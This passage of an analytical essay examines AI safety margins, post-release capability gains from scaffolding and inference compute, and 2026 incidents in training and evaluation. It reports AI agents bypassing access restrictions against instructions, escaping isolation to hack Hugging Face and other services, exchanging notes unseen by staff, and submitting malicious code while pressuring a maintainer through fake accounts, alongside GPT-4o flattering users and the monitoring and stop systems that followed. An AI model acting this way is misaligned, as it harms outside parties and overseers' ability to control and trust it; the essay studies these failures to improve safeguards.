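Anthropic has since moved away from such fixed distances. A 2024 revision kept the fourfold interval but allowed six months between tests instead of three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that version 3.0 of the policy gives less weight to whether a model has crossed a threshold and more to an overall assessment of risk in regular reports. The new version also weakened the company's promise to stop, partly because of competition.

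In practice, the margin now consists mostly of acting before a threshold is clearly crossed. Anthropic restricted access to some of Mythos 5.1's biology abilities even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. For Claude Opus 5.5, it temporarily chose a "wider safety margin" (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026) against attempts to get round the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Stricter safeguards create this kind of margin but also block more harmless requests.

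This is a reasonable response to uncertainty. Nobody knew how much effective compute separated a warning sign from a dangerous ability, so the sixfold buffer was less precise than it sounded. However, outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's overall judgement was cautious enough, whereas they could check whether it had tested after a fourfold increase. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a compromise in which developers would keep thresholds such as CB-2 but add warning levels below them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has removed.

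### Would the tests catch a sudden change?

Judging whether a model has reached the CB-2 threshold has become harder. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June 2026, described the judgement as much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Most participants in two 16-hour planning exercises thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the plans without it, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. If the two estimates are comparable, the time saved nearly doubled in less than two months. Yet no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the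 novelty of its ideas.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have put it above. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

His doubt seems justified. Poor judgement may be like the one hard step in the ten-step cyberattack, which an average score can hide. Testing each weakness separately, as the proposal for warning levels suggests, would help more if the improvement came from a new model than if a user found a better way to work with a model already on sale.

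Anthropic has at least limited who could do that. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. These restrictions still offer some protection if the verdict on CB-2 is wrong.

### A flawed update that passed

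In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed a much less dangerous problem in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreeing with their doubts, encouraging their anger and supporting impulsive plans.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. Three days after completing the release, the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

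OpenAI later reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably encouraged the flattery. The trial with users relied on much the same signal. People often like flattery, so their approval helped cause the problem in training and made it look like an improvement in testing. More trials of that kind would have given OpenAI more confidence in a bad update. A test can catch a training error only if it doesn't share the flaw that caused it, and here the testers' vague unease was more informative than the numerical results.

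The company could undo the mistake quickly because the flattery was obvious within days and the model ran on the company's own servers. The company has since said it will block a release over problems like this even when the measurements look good.

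## Capabilities gained or discovered after release

A test before release shows what a model can do with the testers' prompts, tools and budget. After release, many more people use the model and try other methods, and some spend far more on a single task than the testers did. The model can therefore become more capable in practice while its parameters stay the same. Some users can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of data, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

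### One model, three scores

In late November 2025, the team behind a public leaderboard for AI agents published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the score rose over the next few days. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%. The team then checked the failures by hand and found eight tasks where the grading program had wrongly marked the model down, because of tiny rounding differences or because the model had used a valid method that the team hadn't expected. After the team corrected these grades and dropped one impossible task, the score was 95%.

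Nobody changed the model's parameters between these scores. Better scaffolding raised the score from 42% to 78% by unlocking abilities. The further rise to 95% came from abilities that were already visible in the model's answers but that nobody had noticed.

People can also get more ability from a model by using more computation when they run it, letting it work longer or make many attempts. That doesn't explain Carlini's result, because the run with Claude Code cost about $87, compared with more than $150 for the run with the old scaffold, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

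Testers need a different approach for each of these cases. To find an unnoticed ability, they need wider tests and more careful grading. To find one that better scaffolding would unlock, they need to think of the scaffolding before an attacker does. If an ability only requires more computation, they can find it by using more.

Grading errors also matter more as models improve. When the team built CORE-Bench, the best score was around 20%, and few of its grading mistakes had shown up. These mistakes became important only when a model could solve nearly every task.

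### Measuring an enhancement in training compute

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after its initial training, without repeating that training. It is hard to compare one with another, because ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a history quiz may mean very different things. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, offered a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. (This is Tom Davidson, not the Davidson who studied lakes.) It takes four steps to calculate:

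1. Train a model with an amount of computing power C and measure its score.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score.
3. Work out how much computing power, C', it would take to train a model that reaches the new score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C' by C.

If a model scores 40% alone and 60% with a calculator, and it would need five times the training compute to score 60% alone, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

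Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Showing the model examples of step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on some maths tests | None | Up to 10 times |
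| Scaffolding | A program with which the model explores several approaches and learns from failed ones | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing a solution | Producing 100 answers and submitting the one that a second model rates highest | More than 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions to coding puzzles | More than 22 on programming | 0.04% | Unchanged |

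Most of the enhancements they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training compute. They estimated that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so fine-tuning it would usually cost less than $500,000. Very few organisations could afford to train GPT-4, but many could afford to improve it if they had the necessary access.

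Step-by-step reasoning is the best-known case from this period. In 2022, Jason Wei and other researchers showed language models a few worked examples that gave the reasoning before the answer, and the models then reasoned in the same way about new questions. With these examples and no further training, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better on school maths problems than a version with 540 billion parameters did with ordinary prompts. Anyone who could type a question into the model could have done the same. Until someone tried it, a test with ordinary prompts would have made the model look much worse at maths than it was.

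Davidson and colleagues ran no new experiments but took scores from other people's papers, so their estimates are rougher than they look. Those papers often reported only that a small enhanced model beat some larger one, which makes many of the gains lower bounds. Other errors make the gains look too big. For example, researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique did well, and the large version of PaLM had too little training for its size, which made it easier for the small version to beat. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, the gains were smaller.

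A huge gain can mean that training compute is a bad way to improve at the task. If a hundred times the compute adds only one point to a score, an enhancement that adds one point has a gain of 100. The measure doesn't work when a model can't do a task at all without the enhancement. No amount of training would let a model run a chemistry experiment without a connection to a laboratory, but researchers have connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and used it to synthesise several substances.

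Above all, the gains are specific to a domain. The model in the first row of the table could use both a calculator and a translation tool, but it got no better at translation, where its gain was about 1.

### A tenfold gain and a sixfold margin

Suppose a model trained with 1 unit of compute passes its tests, and the developer expects danger to begin at 6 units, the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first safety policy. Someone then finds an enhancement that improves performance on the dangerous task as much as ten times the training compute would. The model now performs that task like one trained with 10 units, well past the 6-unit threshold. With this enhancement, any model trained with more than 6/10, or 0.6 units, would be dangerous, and this model had passed that level before the developer tested it.

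At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated for frontier training, training compute takes about a year and a half to grow tenfold. A developer might test several new models in that time. A new prompt or scaffold can improve performance on one task as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, and it can do so in an afternoon, without a training run or an approval step.

An enhancement reduces the margin only to the extent that it improves performance on the dangerous task. One equivalent to ten times the compute in school maths may add nothing in virology, leaving the margin there unchanged. If an enhancement were equivalent to twice the compute in virology, it would cut the sixfold margin to threefold. Two enhancements that are each equivalent to three times the compute would together give nine times if their effects multiplied fully, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that each extra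 enhancement for the same task helps less than the one before. They had too little data to check, and nobody knows whether the combined gain has a ceiling.

### What METR could add to GPT-4

METR tried to measure the gain directly in 2024. It put together 195 tasks, including writing programs, repairing servers and answering hard science questions, and ran a series of GPT-4 versions on them, each with something added. This is much closer to a controlled experiment than comparing scores from different papers.

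The model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks after pretraining alone. OpenAI's post-training raised this to about 30%, a gain that METR puts at 26 percentage points before rounding. METR then rewrote the prompts and added tools for editing files, browsing the web and looking at images. It also trained a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings and used it to pick the best of eight actions at every step. The success rate rose to about 38%, but the extra 8 points weren't statistically significant.

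OpenAI's 26-point gain was about as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffolding. But once a competent developer has done the post-training, outsiders may find it hard to add much. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, which suggests that accidentally making a model perform worse is easier than greatly improving it.

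METR qualifies this result. The tasks weren't especially dangerous, and OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 harder on everyday skills than on those an attacker would want, which may have left more room to improve the latter. METR also had to fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and someone with the model's parameters could have done more.

Developers also train models to use techniques that users discover. Today's reasoning models work through problems step by step because developers trained them to, so asking them to do it helps much less than it did with earlier models. Once a model has been trained to use a technique, every test of the model includes it. The risk comes mostly from the period between a technique's discovery and the first tests that use it.

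### When a new scaffold helps

More recent comparisons of scaffolds seem to contradict each other. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the specialised scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers with METR's own general ones. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did no better than METR's ReAct, a minimal scaffold in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. When the researcher resampled the results to see how much they owed to chance, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex came out ahead of METR's scaffold for GPT-5 only 14.5% of the time.

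The same Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench when it was run in the same Claude Code. The CORE-Bench team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that the detailed instructions in the team's old scaffold might have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. If tuning were the main reason, I would expect METR to have seen some benefit too. The tasks were different, so this isn't conclusive, but the gain on CORE-Bench seems to have come largely from replacing a scaffold that didn't suit the model. Opus 4.1, the previous model, did worse in Claude Code than in the old scaffold, scoring 42% instead of 51%.

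Gains from scaffolding are always measured against some other scaffold. The jump from 5% to 71% in Project Naptime may have been so large partly because the original tests gave GPT-4 Turbo so little scaffolding.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds each on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but by only about 6 for GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's models, scaffolding mattered most on these questions for the most capable one, contrary to Starace's prediction that it would matter less for more capable models.

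There are three reasons for some caution about the 28-point gap. It excludes runs that failed because of a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Finally, Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes, which developers train to do some of the planning that a scaffold would otherwise provide.

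In programming the differences look smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 points. But the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) used for each solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Developers usually charge by the token, so a scaffold that adds no new capability may still make an existing one affordable to use on a large scale.

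A developer can deal with much of this before release by testing the model with several good scaffolds instead of one. It can also test for the skills that make a scaffold useful, such as noticing and correcting a mistake halfway through a long task. A model that can do this well needs a wider safety margin, because a better scaffold will probably add little to the abilities of one that can't.

### Buying ability with computation

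Users need no skill to spend more money on running a model, and the extra spending can improve its results. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which the institute and a company called Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. Until late 2025, a larger budget had rarely changed the results, because models got lost or stuck. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10.

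Token budgets matter most for long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and sometimes billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most important for safety. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

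The AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimated the length of cyber task at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that this measure doubled every 4.7 months when the budget stayed at 2.5 million tokens. A sevenfold increase is nearly three doublings, so the larger budget raised the estimate by as much as roughly 13 months of progress would. Developers can benefit from this, because running today's model with a large budget gives some idea of what next year's model will do with a small one. AISI thinks such experiments could help with forecasting.

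More computation doesn't help on every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. The table compares scores at the top of the usual token range with scores at the study's higher limit.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
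|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard maths problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains in the two computing tests were small partly because evaluators already use high limits there. That explanation does not apply to medicine, where the models hardly improved even with more than 600 times the usual budget. Similarly, when METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed.

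AISI thinks that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues have some evidence for this. On the expert questions, letting a model submit answers repeatedly added 25 points if it learned each time whether it was right, but only 9 if it didn't. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, while someone planning a biological weapon may not find out for months and may never learn which step went wrong. If feedback is the main reason extra computation helps more on some tasks than others, large computing budgets should worry us more in cybersecurity than in biology, and a developer would need different margins for the two dangers, even for the same model.

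### Teams of agents

Another way to spend more is to run many copies of a model at once. The simplest approach is to let them work separately and keep the best result. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. The returns diminish quickly. Ninety extra attempts, from ten to a hundred, add less than the nine that took the total from one to ten.

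Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, looked for a way round this. They put copies of a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, into teams of ten that shared notes on a forum. They then ran several teams separately and kept the best result. On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team scored 79 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula then gives these expected scores:

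| Agents in total | Best agent working alone | Best team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 79 |
| 100 | 82 | 92 |

The actual advantage of teams on this task was slightly larger than the formula predicts. Ten teams of ten agents beat a hundred separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks, and their scores across all twelve were 27% higher on average. On the one cybersecurity task, the advantage was about 17%. At the same cost, the small model's teams also beat a frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol, on four of the eight tasks where Wang and colleagues could compare them. A developer who tested the small model one copy at a time would not have known that teams of it could do this.

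But when the researchers tried a single team of a hundred on four tasks, it did worse on all four than either a single team of 64 or ten teams of ten. Every task also came with a program that could score each attempt automatically. Without one, somebody has to work out which of the hundred results is best.

Other studies found less benefit from teams. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that teams beat single agents on long programming tasks but cost three to seven times as much. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team that divides up the work with one agent that has the same number of calls to the model. The team's advantage was 1.5 percentage points, well within the noise. Even when the team used two to three times the computation, it only tied. Some of the apparent benefit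 of teamwork may come from the extra computation.

The most striking result so far came from a far larger team of agents than any of these. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents took about 88 hours and wrote around 130 billion tokens. That is about 2,600 times the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed for an attempt at one of its cyber tasks.

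In this case, OpenAI hadn't released the model, was still training it, and switched the agents to an improved version partway through, so it isn't a clean example of a fixed model becoming more capable. Staff also pooled the best ideas from different groups of agents and passed them on. We can't tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the model. But the case does show that a safety test's budget can fall far below what a rich and determined user might spend.

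### Drift, and a supplier who can stop it

Computation also gets cheaper. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the number of tokens added about the same amount to the success rate, which in the example would be a little over 5 percentage points. If the price of tokens halved, an attacker could buy twice as many with the same money and gain those 5 points without anyone training, testing or releasing anything new.

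After release, a model's capabilities change much more like the lake than like Fermi's reactor. No one decides how capable the model should be next month. Its capabilities grow in many small steps as prices fall, scaffolds improve and users share what works, and people the developer doesn't know take most of these steps.

Still, users of a hosted model depend on a single supplier that can watch how they use it, unlike the farmers who spread fertiliser around a lake. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer can monitor its model's inputs and outputs, switch off particular features and limit how often anyone uses it. They think that a developer who does this well may need a smaller safety margin. Limiting use is an obvious response to attackers who get more capability from a model by using more computation, although some would spread their work over several accounts. If restrictions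 aren't enough, the developer can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Developers can't apply these measures to a model that people have downloaded or stolen.

Developers can also retest a model whenever someone publishes a better scaffold or the price of computation drops. AISI's set has 71 cyberattack tasks, so five attempts at each would cost about $3,600 at $10 an attempt. Newer models may cost more to run, but a frontier developer could still easily afford the tests. Retesting for biological weapons is slower and more expensive, because the most informative tests need experts who can spend days working with the model.

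Retesting helps only if the developer hears about a new technique before it does much harm. AISI notes that malicious users differ widely in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, so a developer can't assume that the first person to find a technique will be typical of the rest. Carlini told the CORE-Bench team about the better scaffold within days. But someone who found a better way to attack computer networks would have good reason to keep it secret, and the developer might learn of it only from its own monitoring or from the victims.

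## Risks during training and internal use

The stepwise argument assumes that a model can't do much harm before its release. On that assumption, testing a model is like raising the nutrient load in one walled-off bay, where any damage stays in the bay. But containment failed several times in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other people's computers during training, tests and internal use. In some cases the developers took months to find out.

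### Tests that act on the world

A chatbot under test can only produce text, and staff can read it before anyone acts on it. Frontier developers now build agents, which are models that use tools to run programs, change files and sometimes use the web. An agent checks the result of each action before choosing the next. It needs to practice this during reinforcement learning, so a training run contains a very large number of attempts in which the agent takes real actions on real computers.

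OpenAI now thinks that research needs tighter containment than a public product. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the company's reasons. Models in research haven't finished the safety training and reviews that come before release. Researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than any customer would, as with the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. During training, agents also take huge numbers of actions that no person looks at one by one.

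Tests of dangerous abilities are riskier still, because evaluators often switch off the safeguards that would make a model refuse or stop. If the isolation fails while these safeguards are off, the model gets out without them.

Evaluators can cut a model's connection to the internet, but that makes the test less realistic. A model that behaves well on a sealed network may behave differently when it can reach other people's websites. Ecologists face the same trade-off when they wall off a bay to keep out fish that stir up mud.

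### Failures that tests missed

In July OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn its long-task model from staff. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI, it often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the task came from a public contest that asked for entries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed the contest's rules instead. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published its entry. A 30-minute test would have ended before the model got past those restrictions.

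OpenAI had designed its existing tests for models that worked on shorter tasks. If a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something seriously wrong in each hour of work, a one-hour test would almost never reveal the problem, but over a 100-hour task the chance is nearly 10%. Long tasks also make failures harder to recognise, because each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved.

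OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Small failures led to better tests before more people got access, as the stepwise argument requires. But OpenAI got this evidence by exposing its own systems, and GitHub, to a model that had passed the earlier tests.

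### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, also in July, was much more serious. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation, compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test the full range of the agents' cyber abilities.

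Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the agents also hacked four other services. The agents had been leaving each other notes for months without employees knowing. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on July 5, the day after an internal service the agents were using became unstable and stopped.

Two details count especially against the stepwise argument. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the model would never have reached a release gate. OpenAI also believes, after testing this in retrospect, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, which would mean the public was less protected from a model in testing than from the models OpenAI was selling.

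The risks start well before release, and they can be greatest when a model has the fewest safeguards. Release adds new dangers because large numbers of people can then use the model, and some of them want to cause harm.

### A government test

Later that month, AISI had a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI was using its standard set-up for cyber evaluations, though this was not a pre-release test, as Anthropic had published its own tests of the model in June. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

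In the worst run, the AI submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The project didn't accept the code and there was no real-world harm, but AISI (2026) calls this a serious incident.

The problem affected more than one company's models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

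AISI then recreated the situation in simulation to find out why the model had attacked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

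A developer therefore can't learn how a model will act just by asking it what would be wrong. It also can't safely dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model seemed to think nothing was real, since Mythos 5 appears to have concluded the same about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence.

### Old incidents in the records

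Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of past tests and found three other incidents, in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. But the search had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

All four incidents happened in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as severe.

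The result of the wider search is reassuring about how often such incidents happen, but the delay in discovering this one is not. Anthropic did not learn that an early version of Opus 4.6 had entered someone else's system until months after it released the model. Staff who decide whether to release a model can use only the evidence they have found, and in this case nobody had read the most relevant evidence, which was in the company's own records.

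In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe behaviour. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and bypassed limits on its web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

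A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that these models were doing ordinary tasks such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data, not attempting cyberattacks. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but users give models vague tasks every day. Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were good enough.

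Persistence was also a concern with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI held back in September. The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Finding persistence at two companies is worrying because developers want more of it, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't much use.

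### Stopping partway

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. The table leaves out decisions to delay a release.

| What stopped | What led to it | What OpenAI did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to the long-task model | Failures in internal use | Built new tests and monitored whole sessions |
| Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's abilities | Strengthened isolation and widened monitoring |
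| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, until August 28 | The same two developments | Set stricter safety and security requirements for training |
| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | An agent in training reached the internet | Added barriers in two independent layers |

OpenAI paused part of its development over safety concerns, which Forlini reports was a first for the company. A lake, by contrast, doesn't stop taking in nutrients because some of its plants have died. In its August account, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If the total for the models and their monitoring is fixed, a sixth of it now goes to monitoring.

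TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI also won't continue training the model involved in the September incident and plans a fresh run with alignment improvements. People can rarely return a natural system to an earlier state and start again from there, so the ability to restart is one of the clearest differences between AI development and drift.

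But the stops were partial. In August, smaller-scale training and work on products for customers continued, as did some training of Astra that met the new security requirements.

How much the stops support the stepwise argument also depends on what prompted them. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra on August 7 because evaluations over the previous few days had shown strong cyber abilities. A gate should work this way, with a test giving warning before the harm. In the Hugging Face attack and the September incident, people stopped after a model had got out. This is still better than never stopping, but it is like lowering a lake's nutrient load after part of the lake has turned murky, which works if the damage is small and spreads slowly enough.

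The September incident also shows that fixing one failure doesn't necessarily prevent the next. It came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter requirements. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in training got online and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

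Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff who received an alert about a critical security boundary had 30 minutes to show that it was false. Otherwise, they were supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring worked well in September, especially compared with the months when agents had exchanged notes unseen, but the step between noticing a problem and stopping the activity was the weak point.

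### Why OpenAI released Astra

Astra is a good test of what a pause can achieve, because OpenAI later released the model and placed it in its highest category of cyber risk. In August, while that rating was still uncertain, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls and a pause on internal Astra work that didn't yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, but that OpenAI intended to release it eventually.

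On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The delay had therefore not shown the model to be less capable than the company feared. If anything, the later evidence was more worrying, since Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on the safeguards against people, or the model itself, using those abilities to cause harm.

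OpenAI trained Astra to refuse misuse more firmly. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Separate systems check conversations for misuse. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

OpenAI built a test for unauthorised action by the model from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. It checked whether a model would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. The released product also includes monitoring that can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority.

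The fall from 56% to zero is a large improvement and suggests that OpenAI learned something from the attack. But the test covers one known failure, and a model can stop making that mistake while still making others. A result of zero also doesn't rule out a small risk. If a model passed 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which matters when millions of people use it. The refusal rate also leaves room for repeated attacks. If an attacker tried eight different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would get past the model's refusals about half the time, leaving the other safeguards to stop the attack.

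Critics had already asked whether OpenAI was keeping its own promises. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI never halted all work on Astra, and it restarted the large training run for future versions four days before announcing that the current version had reached the Critical level.

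OpenAI can reply that it had put new requirements in place first, and the promise does allow development to resume once the company has specified its standards. But the company also decides what those standards are. OpenAI identified the threshold, strengthened its safeguards and went past it within a month. That may well have been the right decision, but the pause is weak evidence that developers would stop at a dangerous threshold if the safeguards couldn't be ready so soon.

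### Stopping faster

In November OpenAI published the rules it now follows for research, internal use and release. It trains frontier models without internet access and uses its strongest models to search continually for ways through the barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work should stop automatically. A model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

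OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, without relying on each researcher to build a working off switch. The models also stop if the system itself fails. This addresses the fault that let the September run continue.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. In September the agent was online for about 2 hours and 40 minutes in total. If staff had used the new system as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the total would have been about 16 minutes, nearly all of it spent detecting the problem. That is harmless if the agent is asking a chatbot questions, but it may be too long if the agent is stealing passwords or copying a model's parameters to another computer.

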